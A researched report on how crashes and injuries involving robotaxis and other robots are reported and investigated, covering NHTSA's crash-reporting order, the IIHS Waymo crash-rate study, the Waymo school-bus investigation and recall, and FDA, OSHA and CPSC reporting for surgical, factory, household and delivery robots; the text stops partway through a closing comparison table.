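In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, a check on a company's compliance, into Tesla's crash reports. The agency had noticed that Tesla submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of getting notice of them. Some of the late reports arrived in a single batch and others over time. Tesla told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays, and that it had fixed the problem. The agency set out to establish the cause and extent of the delays,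 whether Tesla's fix worked, and whether any reports were still missing or lacked required information.

The Tesla inquiry is about whether the company reported crashes on time. In San Francisco, the crash was already known, and the question was what Cruise had said about it. NHTSA could spot Tesla's delays by comparing the date of each crash with the date of the report, but that check works only for crashes that a company eventually reports. To find the others, the agency has to rely on police reports, news stories and complaints from drivers.

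Late reports can also do harm, even if they are accurate. NHTSA uses crash reports to decide which crashes to follow up while the evidence is fresh, and it extended the deadline from one day to five on the grounds that five was soon enough. A report that arrives months later can still help the agency find a pattern, but the car may have been scrapped by then.

A company can also be unaware of a crash for more innocent reasons, although the effect on the data is the same. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB investigators, although it was already collecting other data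 from its cars to evaluate the system. Under the "notice" rule, the reporting deadline started only when Ford heard about the crashes. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to find and report crashes wherever they have the technical ability to monitor their vehicles.

That change would remove an incentive against building good crash-notification systems. A carmaker with such a system has more crashes to report and looks worse in the public figures than one without, which can wait for a customer to complain. NHTSA kept the definition in 2026.

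NHTSA has stronger tools for questioning a single company. In its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), the agency used the same statutory power to ask Tesla how it had certified that its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, met federal safety standards. A Tesla officer had to sign the answers under oath, and anyone who falsified or withheld information risked up to 15 years in prison. The order did not concern late crash reports, but a similar one could require Tesla to explain them in detail.

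### What the crash reports leave out

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, and anyone can download them. They include the company's name, the vehicle model, the month, the type of road and the company's description of the crash. But the data has serious gaps, some of which NHTSA created deliberately.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential three of the items researchers would most want: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions for which the company had designed it, and the narrative. The version would show whether crashes became rarer after a software update, and the narrative is often the only place to learn who hit whom. Teoh and his co-authors found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and some companies blacked out the whole text. NHTSA tells companies to limit their requests to specific information and can reject a request,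 but the text stays hidden until the agency's chief counsel decides.

The reports may also be wrong. Because a company must report an allegation before checking it, the first version can lack basic facts, such as whether anybody was hurt. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies have sometimes confused automated driving with driver assistance, and that they need not look for more details after the first report. The agency publishes the companies' reports without verifying them.

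Several commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to add independent verification of crash reports. NHTSA declined, because checks would delay the reports and the agency can investigate when it sees a reason to. The Cruise case gives some support to both sides. Officials discovered the omission without a formal verification step, but they had a video, and the victim's injuries had made the crash important enough for several agencies to pursue. Minor crashes will not get the same attention.

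Duplicate reports make simple counts of crashes misleading. Under the earlier rules, both Cruise and GM reported each Cruise crash, and the contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers reported crashes that Waymo had also reported. Each update to a report added another record. Since June 2025, one company can usually report a crash for all the companies involved, but duplicates are still possible when the companies have different information.

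The largest gap in the federal data is mileage. A company with 100 crashes in 100 million miles has a much better record than one with 20 crashes in a million miles, but the data shows only the crash counts. In 2026, NHTSA refused to add mileage. It said the reporting order was an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and that it could request mileage in an investigation. It also refused to require reports of near misses because they would add to companies' work.

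The present system requires a modest amount of work. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours, and that all the companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on roughly 9,600 reports and updates. Requiring companies to report near misses could multiply the number of reports many times, depending on how a near miss is defined. A robotaxi operator must already know how far its cars have driven, so reporting a monthly total for each city would add little work. NHTSA therefore has a much stronger argument for leaving out near misses than for leaving out mileage.

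### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company voluntarily publishes its mileage. A July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues shows how much work the calculation takes. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body.

They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 for vehicles that can drive themselves without human supervision in certain conditions. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, with a human driving, or without a real crash, such as when a parking gate's arm came down on a car. They also excluded two with unusable narratives, which left 736.

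Most of these were too minor to compare with crashes by human drivers, which are counted only if somebody calls the police. The researchers therefore read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the same crash in an ordinary car, without expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

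Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Human drivers in those urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, excluding motorways, which Waymo did not yet use. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a statistical margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent.

The advantage varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure means very little because it is based on two Waymo crashes in about half a million miles.

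The biggest weakness is that three researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, using partly redacted accounts that Waymo had written. They tried to err against Waymo by counting every "maybe". A check suggested that they had succeeded, because the federal records mentioned police involvement in only 68 per cent of the crashes they had marked "yes". Earlier studies that used other methods, some by Waymo's own staff, also found lower crash rates.

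The roads may also differ in ways the researchers could not correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Without mileage for each type of road, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from better driving rather than easier streets.

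Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, but 31 of its 64 cars were empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Empty cars do make the public safer, though that part of the reduction doesn't measure how well the software drives. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but that could easily be luck. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so they would average only about one over 50 million miles.

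These figures are still strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers did where they operated. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The study does not show whether the same is true of other companies' cars. The researchers found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that met their criteria, 38 of them in 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate because they had no suitable mileage data for Cruise.

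The method will also become harder to use as mileage grows, because three people cannot keep reading every narrative. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than five times the distance in the study. The researchers want NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, mark the best record for each crash, use the same injury categories as police data and ban companies from redacting an entire narrative. The $1,000 damage threshold, introduced after the period they studied, should already exclude many of the smallest incidents.

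## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

In Tempe and San Francisco, investigators got involved after a self-driving car had killed or seriously injured someone. NHTSA can investigate before anyone is hurt. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into Waymo over a single report that a driverless taxi had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta, without hitting anyone. Waymo updated its software and filed a recall, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked.

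### How NHTSA found out

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off, and drivers required to stop must wait until it has finished. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi approached such a bus in Atlanta from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and continued down the other side. The local station WXIA-TV broadcast video that month of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to Michigan Public (2025).

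NHTSA opened its case on 17 October. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report, no crashes and no injuries. The agency thought similar incidents had very probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

No rule required Waymo to report what happened in Atlanta, because the Standing General Order covers only crashes. Waymo later told NHTSA that its monitoring had identified a car passing a school bus on the same day, but the agency learned of the problem from the news. After the Santa Monica collision four months later, Waymo notified NHTSA within hours.

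Much of the later evidence came from Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that film any vehicle passing an extended stop arm. In November 2025, the Austin Independent School District wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a taxi drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the taxi and "while the student was still in the road", according to the trade site The Robot Report. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations, Claims Journal reported.

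*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* attributes Austin's higher count mainly to the cameras there, since in Atlanta somebody had to see a violation happen. The higher count therefore does not show that Waymo drove worse in Austin. The paper's author, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, suggests that other school districts consider fitting cameras when robotaxis arrive. The cameras would be useful even if robotaxis made no mistakes, because they also film human drivers.

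The bus camera footage gave the district a record that Waymo did not control. It could prove that a taxi had driven past the stop arm but couldn't show why, so NHTSA needed Waymo's records. Similarly, in Tempe, only Uber's logs showed how the software had classified Elaine Herzberg.

### The stages of a defect case

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation handles these cases. It can close a case at any stage, and a company can file a recall without waiting for the agency to reach a conclusion.

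| Stage | What NHTSA does | School bus case |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | Gathers complaints and company records to judge whether a safety defect may exist | Opened 17 October 2025, closed in November 2026 |
| Engineering analysis | Studies a suspected defect in more depth, for example by inspecting and testing vehicles | None; Waymo filed a recall during the preliminary evaluation |
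| Recall | Receives the company's account of the defect and remedy, and monitors the repair | Waymo filed on 10 December 2025 |
| Recall query | Checks whether the recall covered the right vehicles and whether the remedy worked | Opened 6 November 2026 |

NHTSA can order a company to recall a defective product if the company refuses to do so. The agency must first announce an initial decision and let the company and the public respond, and the company can challenge the order in court. Most companies file a recall before that point. Waymo called its recall "voluntary", which means only that NHTSA had not ordered it. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of the agency's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had a software fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it. Waymo's safety board decided to file one eight days later.

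NHTSA can get a great deal of evidence even in a preliminary evaluation. In a letter to Waymo on 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for video of each violation from at least 30 seconds before it began until at least 30 seconds after it ended. It also asked for a synchronised reconstruction of the path the software had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users, with a brief explanation of the software's decision. Waymo had to list every relevant software change since March 2020 and any it might make in the next 120 days, and hand over its internal analyses, including drafts.

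In the letter, NHTSA asked about Waymo's remote staff as well as its software. It wanted to know what part the staff played when a car met a stopped bus, and it requested video of any incident involving them. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to answer, and a late or incomplete answer could bring the same daily fines as a late crash report. Waymo could ask the agency to keep business information confidential, so the public may never see some of the most useful answers.

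### A recall after the repair

When a carmaker recalls a defective part, it normally has to find the owners, write to them and arrange free repairs. Waymo owned every affected vehicle and finished updating them all remotely on 17 November, 23 days before it filed the recall report with NHTSA, so the December recall changed nothing in the cars themselves. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on the standard form for describing a defect and its remedy, covered 3,067 driving systems, estimated that all of them had the defect, and stated that Waymo had no owners or dealers to notify.

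According to Waymo, the defect involved a feature designed to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on to clear the road. The feature existed before the August release, but Waymo reported that it caused this behaviour only afterwards.

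Waymo cites tens of millions of miles of good driving as evidence of safety, but a software update can introduce a fault that none of the earlier software had. Koopman raised this possibility before the cause was widely known, arguing that if the violations were new, past mileage had not predicted how safely the cars would behave around school buses. Past mileage is still useful evidence about crashes in general, but it is much weaker evidence about an uncommon situation with its own traffic rules, especially after the software has changed.

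Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, while analysing an increase in cars passing school buses. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and Waymo installed it in stages from 5 November. The corrected software no longer prioritised clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. Every car had the update by 2 December, when Waymo's safety board decided on a recall.

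The recall still put Waymo's explanation on the public record, along with the date the company said it had finished the repair. NHTSA later used that date to separate incidents before the repair from those after it. When OpenAI withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025, it did not have to file anything comparable with a safety regulator.

A recall filing is the company's own account, and NHTSA does not approve a remedy before the company uses it. Waymo reported one faulty behaviour and one cause. If its cars could also pass stopped school buses for other reasons, the update might have worked as described without ending the violations.

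*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to self-driving software that companies can keep updating. Waymo has a reasonable complaint about the recall form, which has spaces for dealer notices and reimbursement plans, most of which it left blank. But the description of the fault and the date of the repair are at least as useful for software as for brakes. An investigator can examine an old brake part, but after a software update, the faulty version may no longer be running in any car on the road.

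### The remote assistant who answered "No"

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, nearly two months after Waymo finished its update, an empty Waymo taxi approached a school bus picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was facing the other way on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the taxi was the first vehicle to stop.

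Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise driverless cars but don't drive them. Another car went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove on while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind followed it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report published on 3 March, bases this account on video evidence. The bus had several external cameras, including some on its stop arms.

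Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. The sixth, the taxi, initially did better than any of those drivers, but then followed a wrong answer from the person assigned to help it.

The recall addressed cars that drove on because their software classified them as blocking a bus. The preliminary report describes a car that stopped and sent a query about whether there was a school bus with active signals, which the assistant answered incorrectly. An investigator who examined only the driving software could miss most of what needs explaining, including what the assistant could see and how clearly, how long the assistant had to answer, what training Waymo had provided, and whether Waymo had any way of catching a wrong answer before the car acted on it.

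Retraining or disciplining the assistant would probably not be enough, because Waymo had built a system in which one wrong answer from someone in another state could lead a car to pass a bus while students were boarding. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any answer that would send a car past a stop arm, or program the car to stay stopped whenever its sensors detected one. Each safeguard would have drawbacks, such as more taxis stuck in traffic when they mistake an ordinary bus for a school bus. Uber faced a similar choice in Tempe and relied on one person in the driver's seat, with little supervision.

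The five human drivers may have ignored the law, but so many violations at one stop could also mean that drivers on a wide road do not notice the signals or do not know that they must stop. In that case, the Austin district could consider moving the stop, and the city or state could look at signs, enforcement or public information. As with the school zones in Santa Monica, a vehicle recall could do none of this. The NTSB has admitted both the school district and Waymo as parties.

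School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstated the board's findings. The preliminary report described the assistant's answer but did not determine a probable cause. The board is also examining other violations in Austin, which may have different explanations. One of them, on 14 January, involved a bus on a special-needs route. Waymo has been testing its cars with the district's buses to study their light patterns, which suggests it was still working on how its cars recognise the signals.

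The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and was still working on it in November, according to St-Pierre. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. That is a long time to leave a hazard near schools, but NHTSA can press for a remedy in the meantime. Koopman thinks the NTSB's work is valuable mainly because other companies can learn lessons that Waymo would otherwise keep to itself.

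### Did the update work?

NHTSA opened its recall query on 6 November 2026 and announced it three days later. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified in the earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it finished the repair. NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

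This is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the update failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo corrected it. The period after the update may have been several times as long, so it could contain most of the incidents even if they had become rarer. Publicity may also have led schools and bystanders to report violations they would not have reported before. However, an update that fixed this behaviour should have left very few incidents, unless most of the later ones had other causes.

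Outsiders cannot check the pattern, because NHTSA treated both the overall total and the number of incidents Waymo reported as confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) found that the agency's filing listed eight traffic citations from the Austin district. Waymo's recall report had mentioned 12 citations linked to the defect, and the district had counted 19 violations by November 2025. These numbers do not necessarily conflict, because not every violation leads to a citation and the documents may cover different periods. But it is hard to tell whether a problem is shrinking when each organisation counts something different.

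The district said that five of the 19 violations it counted came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. Some of the taxis involved may still have been running the old version, because Waymo did not finish installing the correction until 17 November. The old version does not explain the January incidents, which happened after that date. Koopman wrote early in 2026 that Waymo appeared to have tried and failed twice to fix the problem.

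Waymo replied to the new query that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March. If Austin kept enforcing the law with its bus cameras, several months without a citation there would be a good sign, though part of that time fell in the summer holidays. A lack of citations in cities without bus cameras would be much weaker evidence.

Waymo has also emphasised that none of the incidents involved a collision. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*. The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the cars are safe, because most human drivers who illegally pass a school bus don't hit a child either. Waymo's better argument, made in its recall report, is that its cars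 could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That makes them less dangerous than a car whose driver has not noticed the children.

The comparison with human drivers is harder to judge. School Bus Fleet reported that Austin's district had recorded thousands of violations in the school year, and that people were driving in the vast majority of cases. But people also drive the vast majority of the city's vehicles. Koopman roughly calculated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, which contradicts Peña. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that Waymo, when it announced the recall, said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That could be true even if its cars passed stopped school buses more often than people did.

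A fair comparison would divide the number of violations by the number of times a vehicle met a stopped bus. NHTSA's December letter asked Waymo for the number of these encounters for every vehicle. Publishing both figures by month and software version would show whether the update had helped. The district would need a similar estimate for human drivers, perhaps from the same cameras.

### Keeping the cars away from the hazard

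Without waiting for such an analysis, the Austin district asked Waymo in 2025 to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* reported that Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall in December, it said that it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service.

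Waymo could argue that withdrawing its taxis might make the streets more dangerous. If its cars crash less often than human drivers, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study found, some passengers would switch to a riskier ride. But the district was asking for a pause only at certain hours, and Waymo had options short of a complete withdrawal. Koopman suggests it could have put safety drivers in the cars or used school bus tracking data to route them around the buses.

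In other cases Waymo has accepted limits on where its cars can drive. In 2026 it filed a recall because its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. It had no permanent remedy ready, so it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. All affected cars had those changes by 20 April. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy. Another recall that year was for cars entering closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA recorded that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software.

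Waymo evidently returned to the freeways, because it later reported eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or an injury. California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide and filed another recall covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The second recall that day was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to, a fault Waymo had already corrected in software.

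California could act without waiting for a worker to be hurt or for an engineer to find the fault in Waymo's code. The Austin school district had documented repeated violations near children but could only ask Waymo to stop.

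## Robots in hospitals, factories and homes

NHTSA could investigate Cruise and Waymo because their robots were motor vehicles. A robot that operates on patients, welds car parts or delivers groceries can injure someone just as directly. In the United States, which agency receives a report of the injury depends on where the robot works and the purpose its maker sold it for, and injuries from some robots don't have to be reported to any federal agency.

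### Who must report a faulty surgical robot

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates surgical robots as medical devices. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must file a report within 30 calendar days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if it has not yet established the cause. The deadline is five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has designated that kind of event for faster reporting.

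A hospital has ten working days to report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is.

Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. NHTSA has refused to require reports of near misses from robotaxi companies, so the rules for surgical robots are stricter on this point. But hospitals do not have to report these malfunctions, so if an instrument jerks without touching the patient and the staff restart the system, the manufacturer may never find out.

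The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience.

### Surgical robots from 2000 to 2013

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,624 reports on robotic surgery, filed in MAUDE over 14 years. They covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries, 8,061 malfunctions and 1,028 events with no clear category. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98 per cent of the reports. Surgeons controlled these robots from a console, so the machines were closer to remote-controlled tools than to self-driving cars.

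In 1,557 cases, broken or burnt pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and the surgical team usually had to stop and look for them. Another 1,111 reports described electrical sparks or damaged instrument covers, with 193 injuries. In 1,078 reports, instruments moved, stopped, or switched on or off unexpectedly, with 52 injuries and two deaths.

The researchers could calculate rates because the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, published how many operations surgeons performed with its robots. The yearly number of reports rose about 32-fold after 2006, but deaths and injuries stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards. Without the number of operations, the rise in reports would have made it look as if the robots were rapidly becoming more dangerous. Researchers needed Waymo's mileage for the same reason.

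Even the rates are hard to interpret. Reports of broken instruments jumped in mid-2012, around the time the manufacturer changed how it reported broken cables. In early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery, which probably prompted more reports. Deaths were about nine times as common in heart, chest, head and neck operations as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The researchers suggest that those operations were more complex and that the surgeons were less used to working with robots.

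A death report also does not mean that the robot caused the death. The researchers read the death reports filed before 2013 and found that most contained little or no information about what had happened. They could attribute about a third of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and 7 per cent to mistakes by the surgical team. The NTSB spent 20 months investigating Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, but the public record on most of these patients has too little detail to begin such an inquiry.

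Alemzadeh and her co-authors warn that incidents are under-reported in MAUDE, and they treat their counts as lower bounds. They assumed that companies missed few deaths and serious injuries, since the law requires those reports. But they also found 160 reports that described an injury but listed the event type as "malfunction" or "other", so a researcher who relied on event type would have missed them.

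This study is now old, but *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still treats it as the most comprehensive source on the subject. Later studies are narrower. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports on hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021, and the most common problem was hardware that failed during the operation. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 reports on Intuitive's robot from 2013 to 2023, of which 2,084 describe harm to a patient. It aimed to train software to sort reports, so the proportion of harmful events may not be typical.

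### Medical devices with AI

In 2021 Acclarent, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi is not a robot, but a surgeon who trusts a wrong position can do the same damage as a robot that moves to the wrong position. In the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, with at least ten people injured by November 2025, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted in Tuoi Tre News.

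These figures justify an investigation, but they can't show that the AI made TruDi worse. The second period was longer, surgeons may have used the system more often, and the FDA warns that its reports cannot establish a cause. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports prove only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Two patients who had strokes after surgery are suing in Texas, and Acclarent denies their allegations. In one case, Reuters could not see the surgeon's records because a court order protects them. An investigator with access could compare the positions TruDi displayed with the patients' scans, if the system stored those positions.

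*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 MAUDE reports on devices with AI from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 per cent of the reports, and the two most common were a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The location of the event was missing from every report, and the date was missing from about a third. In 73 per cent, nobody had recorded whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent of reports on medical devices in general. Only two reports listed the event type as "death", and the text of both indicated that the device was not to blame.

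The researchers argue that the form itself is poorly suited to AI. It asks about malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but AI can do harm without malfunctioning in the usual sense. A diagnostic system may run exactly as designed and still perform poorly on patients who differ from those in its training data. A doctor who sees one wrong result has no reason to suspect a pattern.

Recall rates are a more direct test of whether a body matters. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that companies had recalled 43 of them. Companies recalled 12.1 per cent of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1 per cent of those that were standalone software. After adjustment for other differences, the combined devices were still about 4.5 times as likely to be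 recalled at any given time (uncertainty range 1.9 to 10.7).

Physical devices may be less safe because they have more parts that can fail. But a broken part is easier to notice than a wrong answer on a screen, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. The study also gives a reason to doubt that reports lead to recalls. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. Some reports may exist under another product name, but the companies or the FDA probably discovered many of these faults in other ways.

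The FDA has lost some of the staff who could follow up such reports. Its main unit for testing medical AI had about 40 scientists in early 2025 but lost about 15 to layoffs and departures, Reuters reported. In September 2026 the agency issued draft guidance on surgical robots and planned a public workshop on systems with autonomous or remote capabilities (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Greater autonomy would make investigations harder, because a surgeon who controlled every movement can explain what they were trying to do, but investigators would need the software's records to explain movements the software controlled.

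### Factories and homes

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old factory worker entered an enclosed area with three robots to adjust a sensor. The worker asked the operator to restart the machines and watched them complete two cycles. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into the space around one of the robots, and it came down and killed them. This account comes from The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in an online register of robot accidents.

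Under federal workplace safety rules, an employer must report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours. It has 24 hours to report an injury that puts a worker in hospital or causes the loss of a limb or an eye. These deadlines are much shorter than the FDA's, but they apply to the employer, not the robot's manufacturer. OSHA inspectors look for violations of safety rules and can fine the employer, but they cannot recall the robot, even if other factories use the same model.

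In February 2019, a worker entered a machine to fix a laser, closed its interlocked door and suffered ruptured intestines when a robotic arm struck the worker. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, based on an OSHA record, contains little more detail than that. An interlock is meant to keep a machine from running while its door is open, so closing the door from inside may have allowed the arm to move. A safety investigator would want to know why the design made that possible.

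Counts of robot accidents are also unreliable. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) searched OSHA's accident records since 1984 for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, so the OSHA search missed at least half of them. Most factory robots of that period repeated programmed movements and would hardly count as embodied AI, but accidents with more complicated robots are unlikely to be counted any better.

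Official findings may not reach investors either. In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, sending 24 workers to hospital, one in critical condition. An official investigation identified the machine as the cause, but *Whose Risks Count?* found no mention of harm from AI in Amazon's annual reports before or after the accident.

The Consumer Product Safety Act covers household robots. A company that makes, imports, distributes or sells a consumer product must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect. This duty is broader than NHTSA's crash reporting because it can apply before anyone gets hurt. But an injury does not automatically trigger it, because the company must first judge whether the information points to a defect or an unreasonable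 risk. That is hard to judge when a robot's behaviour depends on its software, the clutter in a room and what a child does. The commission can seek a recall, but the Act restricts what the commission may publish about a named company.

### Delivery robots and humanoids

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine passengers were hurt. The city's transport company said that the robot had left the scene, which might be an offence, and that the police would have to establish what had happened, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

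Starship Technologies, which operated the robot, disputed part of this, saying its data showed the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that the company blamed the error on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

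If the company's explanation is right, its own robots are now safer, but the advertisement and the signals could still confuse another company's robots. As in Santa Monica, part of the fix might be up to the city. An independent investigator could test the explanation by replaying the robot's camera recordings.

The company's account also came first after a cyclist collided with a Yandex delivery robot in Nizhny Novgorod, Russia, in August 2026. Yandex said its specialists had quickly analysed the system and found that the robot was moving at minimal speed and had stopped several metres away, according to НИА Нижний Новгород's *Стали известны детали ДТП с роботом‑курьером в Нижнем Новгороде* (2026). That account would largely clear the robot of blame, and Yandex held the data that could confirm or contradict it.

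In the United States, NHTSA's crash reporting covers motor vehicles made for roads, so it generally excludes small robots built for pavements. Many states have laws on these robots, but the laws mostly deal with matters such as speed, weight and insurance. An injured pedestrian may therefore have to sue to get any evidence. According to InternetUA's *Робот спричинив ДТП і втік* (2026), a 73-year-old woman in Arizona has sued Starship, alleging that a robot knocked her down and kept ramming her as she tried to get up.

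Humanoid robots fit the existing categories even less well. A video that circulated in June 2026 shows a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree kicking a small child in the stomach at a public show. Herda (2026), in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, called who was to blame the central question. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, described the kick, which happened during a martial arts display, as an accident that ended well. Nobody can tell from the video alone whether the robot was following a fixed routine, responding to an operator or choosing its own movements, and each possibility would call for a different remedy.

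The table compares the main US reporting duties when a robot injures someone.

| Robot | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the authority looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Manufacturer to the FDA; hospital to the manufacturer, and also to the FDA after a death | Usually 30 calendar days for manufacturers, ten working days for hospitals | A device problem that needs correcting |
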